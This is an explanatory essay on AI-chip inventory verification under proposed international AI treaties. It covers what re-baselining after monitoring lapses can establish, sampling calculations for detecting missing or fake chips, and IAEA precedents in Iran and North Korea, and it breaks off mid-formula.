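# What re-baselining an AI chip inventory cannot restore after monitoring lapses

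## Continuity of knowledge, recounts and the facts each can supply

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence would have states keep their AI chips in declared places where foreign inspectors can monitor them. AI chips are specialised processors, mostly designed by Nvidia, that developers use to train and run large AI models. Some proposals would keep part of the stock switched off. Inspectors would count the chips once, then rely on seals, cameras, meters and visits to show that nothing had changed. Nuclear inspectors have long worked this way, and they call the unbroken record continuity of knowledge. If the record breaks for some or all of the chips (a lapse), inspectors can re-baseline by counting and identifying everything again and restarting monitoring from the new count. This gives them a good picture of the stock on the day of the recount, but they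 may still not know what happened to the chips during the lapse.

### Why an agreement would hold chips in store

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group which holds that AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity and that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. Their treaty would therefore halt progress towards such AI, mainly by capping the size of training runs.

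The draft treaty limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a run uses. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and on-site monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. The main limit is slightly below what developers were already using in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

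Computation can't be observed from outside, so the draft controls the chips that perform it. It measures their capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a facility that the state has declared. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. On the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, half the theoretical speed), they would need about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. Ten thousand H100s would reach the ban threshold in 1.2 days. The danger comes from large stores of chips, which are also much easier to find.

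Destroying the chips would be simpler to verify, but Scher and colleagues decided against it because the same hardware can run existing AI services safely. They accept that keeping the chips shortens the breakout time (the time a state would need to reach a prohibited capability). Under the draft, chips may run only while inspectors can tell what they are running. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, owners must power the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must continually confirm that they stay off. This could apply to a lot of hardware at first. The MIRI team thinks chip owners could get around today's remote monitoring, and it expects that mechanisms inside the chips will need two to five more years of development before they could withstand a capable state.

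No agreement of this kind is in force as of October 2026. Scher and colleagues offered their text as an illustration for future negotiators, described its numbers as best guesses, and judged in November 2025 that the political will to adopt it did not exist. The text's custody rules are detailed enough to analyze, but no real lapse has tested them.

### How seals, cameras and registers keep the record

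Under the draft, states get 120 days to bring every cluster above the 16-chip threshold into declared facilities and to submit a register. For each cluster, the register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where these exist, and the connections between them. States must update it at least every 90 days. A state that plans to move chips must give 14 days' notice, the treaty's technical body has to approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until that body certifies their destruction, so a state cannot account for a missing chip just by saying it was scrapped.

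The technical body may also demand chain-of-custody records for transfers, which show who was responsible for which chip and when. Other proposals rely on these records more heavily. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the latest holder in the chain is responsible for any chip that goes missing. Inspectors audit the register at random, on the reasoning that a frontier training run needs so many chips that a sample would probably turn up evidence of diversion, meaning the removal of declared chips from monitored custody. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering chips from the moment of manufacture, recording each chip's declared purpose, and routinely auditing the facilities that hold the riskiest ones.

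Random audits can detect chips that are permanently missing, but a chip that left in March and came back in April will pass an audit in May. The 90-day register has the same weakness, since a state could file two accurate registers with a month of undeclared activity in between. To cover the interval, the draft uses continuous on-site verification by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

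Most of the working knowledge about such equipment comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. It runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has more than 23,000 seals in place, according to agency figures that Scher and colleagues quote. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines containment as the walls, containers and equipment that prevent anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected, and surveillance as the information that inspectors or recording devices collect. Surveillance is valuable largely because it covers the periods when no inspector is there.

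A seal is a containment measure that joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can get inside without opening the seal or breaking the container. When inspectors return, they have to examine the container, the seal and how the seal was attached, because an intact seal is worthless if the crate has a hole in the back. Seals can be passive or active. A passive seal has no electronics, so the inspector checks its number and unique markings. If it has been broken, the inspector learns that the container may have been open, but not when or for how long. An active seal has a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of optical fibre, for example, and logs every opening and closing. The difference matters a good deal for chips, because openings of ten minutes and ten days look the same on a passive seal but are very different events for a hall full of computers.

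While these measures work, inspectors can rely on their earlier findings without measuring everything again, and one failed device need not change that. Where nuclear material is hard to re-verify, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures so that confidence does not depend on only one. *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, a paper by researchers at Purdue University and the American national laboratories Sandia and Oak Ridge, treats confidence in the record as a matter of degree. That confidence depends, among other things, on the time since the last measurement, whether inspectors can authenticate the data, how the system is known to have failed before, and how many kinds of data they collect. A camera that fails for an afternoon while active seals keep logging reduces confidence very little. Losing all monitoring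 at once for weeks is a much harder problem, and inspectors have faced long gaps of that kind in Iran's nuclear programme.

### What re-baselining involves

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes tracking AI chips in two stages. The first is to locate the chips at an initial date, through declarations and physical inspection or by monitoring the factories. The second is to keep monitoring the chips with cameras or on-chip mechanisms.

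Re-baselining repeats the first stage. The inspectors would enter the store, count the units and compare each serial number with the last register they trusted. They would also have to check that the units are genuine, since the IAEA lists borrowed material and dummy items among the known ways of hiding a diversion. Then they would fit new seals and cameras and open a new register. The second stage can run again from that date, but this does not fill in the period when it was not running.

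The MIRI draft has no clause on recovery after a lapse. Its closest provisions concern disputes. Any state may raise a concern about another, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that fails, the complainant can ask for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours and a limit of 20 such inspections a year in any one state. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own stores. If the Council does find a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. These provisions could restore inspectors' access, but they leave open what other governments should assume about the gap in monitoring and whether a clean recount should close the matter.

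Nuclear safeguards have a rule that seems to address gaps in monitoring. In the IAEA's system, a broken seal or a gap in video footage does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and inspectors ultimately resolve such an anomaly by verifying the material itself. This is sensible for a store of plutonium because the main fear is that some of it is missing, and finding all of it there rules out its use in a bomb.

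The rule carries over badly to chips, because a chip can do a month of prohibited work and still be in its place, in working order, when the inspectors return. Reactors are a closer comparison, and there the IAEA does more than count fuel. At some research reactors it continuously measures the temperature and flow of the coolant to calculate how much power the reactor has produced, which can reveal whether the operator has been irradiating targets to make undeclared material. A power meter on a hall of supposedly idle chips could similarly reveal whether they had been used, but only for the period when the meter was running.

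### Present facts and past facts

Inspectors can later recheck how many chips are in the store, which ones they are and what condition they are in, and a lapse in monitoring does no lasting harm to their ability to do so. They cannot go back and observe whether anyone switched the chips on last month, took them away or read out the data stored in them. They can learn about such past events only from traces, meaning physical changes that last until someone looks, or from records made at the time.

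A recount can confirm that chip 4,417 is in rack 12 today. The claim that it has been there since March covers every day since then, and a matching serial number supports only the first and last of those days. Before the lapse, inspectors could make that claim because seals and cameras covered the days between counts. Afterwards, they can only infer it from two matching observations.

Traces and records can both be very good evidence. Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton and analyse the particles they pick up, which can reveal what a plant handled long before the visit. This works because handling nuclear material tends to leave particles behind. Whether computation leaves anything comparable is a separate question. The value of records depends largely on who kept them. The IAEA authenticates data from its own instruments to confirm that they are genuine and come from the right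 device. A host state (the state that holds the chips) may well have its own logs and video from the lapse, and they may be entirely honest. But the IAEA lists false operating data as a concealment method, and the inspectors are there because other governments will not take the host state's word.

Some past facts will turn out to have left neither a trace in the store nor a trustworthy record. Such a fact is "lost for good" if no examination of the chips, their packaging or the building, however thorough, could settle it after the recount. The phrase means only that the inventory can no longer supply evidence of the fact, which people may still know. The host state's own technicians know whether they turned the machines on, and their government may know too. The MIRI draft provides for protected whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and satellite surveillance, any of which could reveal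 a violation years after the chips had stopped providing evidence of it.

However, outside evidence is likely to be lopsided. One credible engineer could establish that the chips ran during the lapse, but it is hard to imagine a witness who could establish that none of them ran on any day of it. An innocent host state may therefore have no way to prove its innocence.

### An example: 10,000 chips and 30 days

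Suppose a host state keeps 10,000 idle H100-equivalents in a sealed store with a complete monitoring record. It then switches off the cameras and meters, cuts the seals and sends the inspectors home. Thirty days later it lets them back in. They count 10,000 units, every serial number matches the register, and every chip passes its tests.

This is the best result a recount can give about the present, but it doesn't show what the chips did during the lapse. Under the draft's assumptions, 10,000 chips running throughout the lapse could have completed about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 25 times the largest training run the treaty would allow. They could also have sat idle, and the count and serial numbers would be the same in either case.

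The high end is more plausible if the host state left the chips installed in racks than if it boxed them. Racked chips that are switched off still have their power supply, cooling and network around them, so the state can run them where they are and shut them down before the inspectors return. To use boxed chips, the state would have to unpack them, fit them into servers, connect them and cool them. At 700 watts for each H100, the chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts, so if they are stored in an ordinary warehouse, the state would have to take them to another site and bring them back. Packing and transport each way would use up part of the 30 days.

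The MIRI draft would probably leave some idle chips in racks and others in boxes. Large data centres could keep their chips in place under monitoring, so idle ones would sit in racks with the power off. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them to shared facilities, where chips that nobody was allowed to use might well stay in their boxes. A store of 10,000 chips is more likely to be an existing data centre, which is easier for a violator to use, than a warehouse.

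## What a recount can establish about the chips now in store

To get the clean result in the 10,000-chip example, the inspectors would have to count the chips, match them to the last register they trusted, run them, and check for substituted parts or altered software. Each step rests on assumptions, and a host state trying to hide a shortage would probably exploit whichever step the inspectors did least carefully.

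### Counting the units

A count shows how many objects in the store look like AI chips. The count is reliable only if inspectors see the whole store and count nothing twice, which is harder to guarantee when a state has several stores. If they count one building on Monday and another on Thursday, the state could move 500 chips from the first to the second in between, and those chips would appear in both totals. To prevent this, inspectors can count every store at once, or seal each room as they finish it and allow no transfers until they have finished the last one.

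Inspectors also have to decide whether to count servers or chips. AI chips usually sit in servers, often eight to a server, and counting servers is much quicker. But a server with seven chips can look the same from the aisle as one with eight. A state could take one chip from each of the 1,250 servers in our example and use those 1,250 chips elsewhere without changing the server count. The inspectors therefore have to open the servers or rely on software that lists the chips inside, which means assuming that nobody has tampered with the software.

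### Matching units to the register

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could check chip accounts using methods, most of which have close nuclear precedents. The inspectors pick a random sample of chip identifiers from the register, and the operator gives them access to those chips so they can check that each one is there.

To find missing chips, inspectors have to draw the sample from the register, because a sample taken from the shelf can't include them. Sampling from the shelf can reveal the opposite problem, a chip that is in the store but not in the register, so a careful team would do both.

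A match proves that the listed chip is present only if the register was right and the identifier really belongs to the unit that carries it. For serial numbers, the second assumption is weak. Anyone can read and reproduce a serial number, so a correct one shows only which chip the unit is supposed to be. Smugglers have already used serial numbers to make servers they had sent to China appear to be still in place, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek*, a think-tank analysis that cites reporting by The Information, and *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The Straits Times's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three defendants in the New York case pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. The charges against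 the other two remain allegations. One of them, a co-founder of the server maker, denies the charges and is due to stand trial on 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The other is a fugitive.

A cryptographic key is much harder to reproduce than a serial number. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, in circuits designed never to release it, and records the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip returns a signature that only the secret key could have produced, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. Because the random number is new each time, an old answer can't be reused. A valid signature proves that whatever answered had access to the secret key. To identify the chip in front of them, inspectors must also assume that nobody has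 copied the key and that the answer came from that chip, not from one in another building. They would therefore want to disconnect the rack from outside networks before the test.

Inspectors could also use a chip's physical fingerprint. Small accidents of manufacture make every chip slightly different, and inspectors can measure the effects, such as the exact speed of particular circuits or the values that some memory cells take when the power comes on. The fingerprint does not depend on a stored secret that someone could steal, and building a second chip with the same irregularities would be extremely hard. The readings shift somewhat with temperature and age, so inspectors have to allow a tolerance. If one genuine chip in 1,000 fell outside it, a check of the whole store would produce about ten false alarms.

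Keys and fingerprints both need a reference from before the lapse. If monitoring stops in April and inspectors first record a chip's fingerprint in May, they can show in June that it is the same chip as in May, but they cannot tell whether it is the one that was in the rack in March. For keys, the manufacturer's list might supply the earlier reference. American inspectors would probably trust Nvidia's list when checking a store in China. They would have less reason to trust a list from Huawei, which is under Chinese jurisdiction, and would want a copy they had obtained before monitoring stopped.

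Baker's hypothetical agreement requires states to ensure that every advanced chip has a unique identifier. The MIRI draft is looser, and a register containing only serial numbers could meet its terms. With such a register, inspectors would have nothing better than serial numbers to compare after a lapse.

### Running the chips

A unit with the right identifier may still not be a working chip of the right type. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with spent fuel, which is stored under several metres of water. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, describe two instruments that image the faint glow (Cerenkov light) that irradiated fuel gives off. The IAEA has approved both for "gross defect" checks, which confirm that spent fuel is present at all. Switching on a chip is a check of about this strength, because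 it rules out an empty shell but doesn't show which type of chip is inside.

To check a chip's type, inspectors have to measure its arithmetic speed, the speed of its connections to other chips, and probably its memory. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) explains how Nvidia adapted its A100 chip for China after the US restricted exports in October 2022. Nvidia blew electrical fuses on finished A100s, which slowed the exchange of data between chips but left their processing power unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. An inspector who tested only arithmetic would accept an A800 as an A100. The slower connections matter because large training runs divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

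A good result proves that the unit can perform at that level today, provided that the inspectors control the test software and know which unit produced the result. A bad result is harder to interpret because a genuine chip that has broken and a convincing dummy both fail to start. The MIRI draft keeps broken chips on the register, so any large store will contain some. If one genuine chip in 100 were dead, a sample of 300 would contain about three, and the inspectors would have to open each one to find out whether it was genuine.

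Performance tests are also slow and need equipment. Racked chips already have power and cooling, but inspectors would need test servers for boxed chips and would have to test them in batches.

### Looking for substituted parts and altered firmware

Someone may have modified a chip even if it is genuine and runs at full speed. The most worrying target is the firmware, the low-level software that controls how a device operates. An agreement might rely on firmware to log or restrict what a chip does, and a host state could replace that firmware with a version that does neither. Baker treats this as a separate problem from missing chips, since inspectors have to verify both that few chips are at undeclared locations and that few chips at declared locations lack the required features.

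Inspectors can read out the firmware and compare it with the approved version. A match proves that the two are identical only if the readout is genuine, and altered firmware could return a copy of the approved version instead. To avoid this, inspectors can read the memory directly with their own equipment. Alternatively, a small piece of start-up code built permanently into the chip can measure the firmware before it runs and sign the result with the chip's key. This second method assumes that the start-up code and the key have not been compromised.

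If the only aim is a clean starting point, the inspectors could skip the diagnosis and reinstall approved firmware on every unit. This would remove most alterations but also destroy the evidence of them, so the inspectors should copy the old contents first.

Inspectors can check for substituted parts by comparing circuit boards with a reference unit, by eye and by X-ray. The most thorough examination destroys the chip by taking it apart, so they can do this to only a handful. Nuclear inspectors face a similar trade-off and tend to use quick tests on large samples and precise tests on small ones. Small samples work for them because a state that removed only a little material from each item would have to tamper with many items to collect enough, and even a small sample would probably include one of them. This argument is weaker for chips, because a state that disables the monitoring on one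 chip gains the use of the whole chip. It gains as much from altering 100 chips as from stealing 100. The sample checked for altered firmware should therefore be about as large as the sample checked for missing units.

### How many units the inspectors have to examine

Inspectors can probably count 10,000 units one by one. If the chips are in racks and have keys, inspectors could also check every key automatically. They need to use a sample for slower checks such as performance tests, direct firmware readouts and physical examination.

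Suppose that a store should hold N units and r of them are false or missing. The inspectors choose n units at random. The chance that the first bad unit escapes is (N − n)/N, the share of the store that they leave unexamined. If it does escape, the chance that the second also escapes is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all r. When r is small compared with the store, the product of these terms is close to (1 − n/N)^r. If the inspectors will accept a chance of at most b of missing every bad unit, they set this expression equal to b and solve for the sample size:

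n ≈ N(1 − b^(1/r))

The IAEA plans its inspections in much the same way. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency's measure is the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to yield a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could make a bomb. The agency's formula also approximates the exact probability. The approximation introduces little error in our example. With 100 bad units among 10,000 and a sample of 295, the exact chance of missing them all is 4.9%, compared with a target of 5%.

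Sample sizes for a store of 10,000 units:

| False or missing units (r) | Sample for a 5% chance of missing all | Sample for a 1% chance of missing all |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 46 |
| 100 | 295 | 450 |
| 16 | 1,708 | 2,501 |
| 10 | 2,589 | 3,690 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

Inspectors can detect a large substitution by examining a small share of the store, because they need to find only one false chip and each extra one gives them another chance. To be 95% sure of finding one, they have to examine 3% of the store if it holds 100 false chips and about 26%, or nearly 2,600 chips, if it holds ten. If it holds only one, they have to examine 95% of the store, so they might as well examine all of it.

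The smallest substitution worth detecting depends on what a state could do with the chips. Nuclear inspectors have an agreed "significant quantity" of material, but there is no equivalent for chips. The obvious candidate is the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold, which for H100s would require a sample of about 1,700 units. That may be stricter than necessary, since 16 chips would take about two years to reach the ban threshold. But on the same assumptions 100 chips would take only about four months, so a sample of 295, which is sized to detect a substitution of 100, is not especially cautious.

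Larger inventories make this worse. If a state declared a million chips, inspectors could detect a 1% loss with a sample of about 300, but they would need to examine about 29,500 to detect a loss of 100 chips with the same confidence. Sampling is good at detecting when a given percentage of chips is missing, but the size of a training run depends on the number of chips, not their share of the inventory.

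The formula also assumes that the host state can't predict which units the inspectors will choose. If the state learns the selection a day early, it can make sure those units are in order, and the calculated confidence is no longer valid.

The calculation also assumes that all units are worth the same. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) points out that the IAEA's usual formula gives every item in a group the same weight, which is generally untrue to some extent. It is also untrue of a store with several generations of chip. Suppose half of the 10,000 units are worth one H100-equivalent each and half are worth four, and inspectors want to detect a loss of 100 H100-equivalents. Using the average of 2.5, they would expect 40 missing units and sample 722. But a state that took only the faster chips would need 25, and its chance of escaping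 detection would be about 15% instead of 5%. Inspectors can avoid this by treating each chip type as a separate group.

Finally, the formula holds only if the test detects every bad unit in the sample. If it detects only half, the sample needed when there are 100 bad units doubles to about 590. If it detects one in five and there are ten bad units, the inspectors could test the entire store and still have an 11% chance of finding none. No sample size will reveal a substitute that passes the test every time, so for high-quality fakes, improving the test helps more than enlarging the sample.

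Even a perfect test on a sample leaves some doubt. NAPPO, a North American plant-protection organisation, likewise warns that sampling plant shipments can never prove that a pest is absent, only that it is rarer than some level, with a known confidence. The 5% in the formula is the chance of missing the bad chips if they exist, not the chance that they exist, which depends on what else the inspectors know about the host state.

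### Chips that were never on the register

Everything so far concerns whether the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed chips exist and match their descriptions. A declaration also has to be complete, and even the most careful recount of declared chips can't establish that none were left out.

The IAEA distinguishes between conclusions about declared nuclear material and conclusions about all nuclear material. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 92 states, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material. It was still evaluating 61 of these for undeclared material or activity, and the other 31 had not brought into force the additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

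Baker's review finds that the agency's older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although all of the weapons programmes were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. Baker also found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, though Iraq and Yugoslavia had plans to. One reading is that checks on declared stocks work so well that states don't try to beat them. That is encouraging for recounts, but it also suggests that a determined violator would keep its prohibited chips outside the declared stock.

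A dispute of this kind has already arisen over which chips the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell in China for about a year. The industry analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of DeepSeek's engineering choices made sense for chips with slow connections, such as the H800. CSIS accepts this as strong evidence that the company uses many H800s, but not as proof that it uses nothing else. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, claims that DeepSeek and its parent company also have at least 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell in China. Checking every H800 in DeepSeek's data centres would not show whether that claim is true.

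The number of chips outside any reliable record could be large. The Washington think tank CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from known cases with a probabilistic model. Still, the median is 14 times the size of the store in our example. A government that had smuggled chips on its territory when it joined an agreement might be tempted to leave them off its first register, since declaring them would mean admitting how it got them.

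Baker lists several ways chips could reach undeclared locations. A state could under-report what its factories produce, run undeclared machines in a known factory, or build a secret factory. It could also divert chips from data centres and stores, in transit, or from facilities that are supposed to destroy them. A recount is meant to detect diversion from data centres and stores, and it might reveal a recent diversion in transit, but it does not help detect secret production.

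Inspectors need other methods to look for undeclared chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list several that don't require the suspected state's consent in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They expect these methods to work best against large facilities and think that coarse energy measurements might catch only large violations. Nuclear experience suggests that inspectors would rely heavily on intelligence agencies. Baker says the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states. The investigation began mainly or entirely with intelligence tips in three of them, and it did not begin mainly with the agency's own routine processes in any.

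### Errors carried over from the old register

A recount can also repeat mistakes that inspectors made before the lapse. If the first register omitted 200 chips in a back room, a later sample drawn from that register will not include them. If it listed some A100s as A800s, inspectors who look only for chips that are slower than listed will accept them again and underestimate what the chips in store can do. And if someone swapped a chip before the inspectors took its fingerprint, a match would confirm only that the substitute is still there.

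A recount can reveal errors that the first inspection missed. Suppose that 100 dummies were in the store from the beginning and the first inspection had a 5% chance of missing them all. A second, independent sample of the same size would reduce the chance of missing them all both times to 0.25%, provided that the test can recognise the dummies. But inspectors can't tell from a dummy when it arrived. The host state may have swapped it in during the lapse, or it may have been there for years while the cameras were working. A reference reading from the unit's first inspection would help settle this. Without one, a fault that inspectors find in the recount could also cast doubt on the record from before the lapse.

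### A new starting point for monitoring

Once the inspectors have corrected the register as far as they can, they can restart monitoring, and from that day it works as well as if it had never lapsed. If the lapse was in April, a seal fitted to a rack in May protects it in June as well as one fitted in March would have, even if the inspectors never establish what happened in April.

The new baseline could be better than the old one, which may have recorded only serial numbers. While the inspectors have access to every unit, they can record its public key, physical fingerprint and measured performance, and save a copy of its firmware. They should keep these records outside the host state. If monitoring failed again, they could then check whether each unit was the same physical chip they had examined at the recount.

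## What nuclear inspectors could and could not reconstruct

The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge in Iran twice, and has had to decide how much its inspectors could still learn about the periods they missed. The first loss concerned the centrifuges and materials that Iran was producing, and the agency says it can't restore that knowledge. The second concerned the enriched uranium that Iran already held, and the agency still wants to restore that knowledge. Inspectors had earlier tried to reconstruct unmonitored periods in North Korea and South Africa, with very different results.

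### How the record broke in Iran

Ordinary nuclear safeguards track nuclear material. Under the 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the IAEA also monitored the workshops that made gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Inspectors kept track of rotors (the tubes that spin) and bellows (the flexible joints between rotor sections), as well as heavy water, which some reactors use, and uranium ore concentrate, the powder that mills make from ore.

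Iran stopped applying these extra measures on 23 February 2021. Under a temporary arrangement the cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and the IAEA could not see them. In September 2021 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board of Governors that confidence in the record had been declining and had recently fallen much further. The Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, quotes a statement in which he said Iran could still stop the decline by giving inspectors access to the equipment. The Jerusalem Post's *Watchdog unable to verify Iran’s nuclear program for over a year* reports that Iran had just agreed to restore access but then kept inspectors out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal.

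Before the first bombing strikes, the IAEA (2025) had already written that more than four years without these checks had caused it to lose knowledge that "will not be possible to restore".

Inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants during those four years because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement still applied. They were at the Fordow plant on 10 June 2025 and at the pilot plant in Natanz on 11 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

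### Why the agency treats the two losses differently

In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025), Grossi wrote that the agency's loss of knowledge about enriched uranium "urgently needs to be addressed". He also wrote that the agency would not be able to restore its knowledge of the production and current inventory of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate.

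He gave no explicit reason for the difference, but the agency's records suggest one. The agency has a good figure for enriched uranium from just before the attacks. It estimates that Iran held 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60% (weapons-grade uranium is about 90%). The estimate is based on Iran's declarations, inspections up to 12 June and the past output of the plants. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, according to a footnote in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), so less than 2% of that material, the most sensitive, was estimated by calculation alone.

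The agency also knows how Iran had packed the uranium. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, notes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the agency has an accurate count of the tagged storage cylinders, sorted by quantity and enrichment. If inspectors could reach the cylinders, they could weigh them, remeasure the enrichment and compare the totals with those from June 2025.

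Inspectors have no comparable figure for centrifuges. They could count the machines in the enrichment plants, which numbered more than 20,000 before the strikes, but after February 2021 they couldn't see how many Iran was making. If they found 2,000 more in a warehouse, they could count those but still not know whether another 1,000 were somewhere else. Iran Watch, a project that tracks the country's weapons programmes, estimates that even a small surplus could fill a small covert plant.

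It is tempting to conclude that inspectors can recover knowledge of materials but not of manufactured items. Heavy water and ore concentrate don't fit this rule, because both are materials that inspectors can weigh. The difficulty is that nobody independent was measuring production. The agency judged that the heavy water plant was operating until the June 2025 attacks, more than four years after inspectors had last checked it. The stock on any later day follows a simple account:

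stock now = last trusted stock + production − declared use − diversion

Suppose the last trusted stock was 100 tonnes and inspectors now find 130. The state says it produced 40 tonnes and used 10, which would account for the increase. But if it produced 60, used 10 and hid 20, inspectors would still find 130. Weighing the stock more accurately would not help, because production and diversion are both unknown and inspectors have only one measurement.

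Inspectors tracked enriched uranium production almost to the day of the attacks, and production has probably been very low since. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concludes that the strikes destroyed or disabled all the centrifuges installed at the three enrichment sites. If that is right and there is no covert plant, only two terms in the equation are still unknown, and a recount could establish how much uranium is missing. However, the IAEA has been unable to verify whether enrichment has stopped.

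Inspectors may not succeed, even though the problem "urgently needs to be addressed." Rauf warns that the strikes may have scattered some uranium or turned it into airborne particles, and that inspectors would have to look for the rest among rubble and unexploded bombs. On 13 June 2025 Iran told the agency that it would take special measures to protect its nuclear materials, which may have included moving them. If inspectors find 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% and Iran says that the other 40.9 kg is under a collapsed tunnel, they may be unable to prove otherwise. Schiff, who works on nuclear issues at CSIS, makes the same point in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (2026) about uranium that Iran might describe as buried or destroyed.

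### No recount by December 2026

In Cairo in September 2025, the agency and Iran agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution about Iran's programme. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to check the stock there, and Iran refused. On 28 February, the United States and Israel began a second round of attacks.

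Diplomacy briefly seemed likely to produce a recount. On 17 June 2026 Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final agreement, due within 60 days, would settle what happened to the enriched uranium. One option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. These dates and terms come from Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, a Persian version of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026.

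In that report Grossi wrote that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency could not locate the 440.9 kg or the 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that seventeen months later they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. As Tabnak points out, none of this proves diversion, since the agency was reporting that it could not check.

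The talks have not recovered. Ravid (2026) reported in *U.S.-Iran talks yield little, raising odds of renewed combat* that a round in late September produced little because neither side would change its position. In early December Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to coordinate outreach to Iran. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States and Iran planned no direct talks, mainly because Iran was insisting on preconditions. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade first, according to The Times of Israel's *Vance meets Gulf officials to open communication channels with Tehran*. The loss that the agency called urgent in September 2025 is now about a year and a half old.

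### North Korea mixed up its fuel rods

The IAEA had faced a similar problem in North Korea, whose safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors could test this claim because plutonium contains a kind of clock. Reactor plutonium includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, and after that it builds up again. If t is the time in years since separation, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly

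e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3

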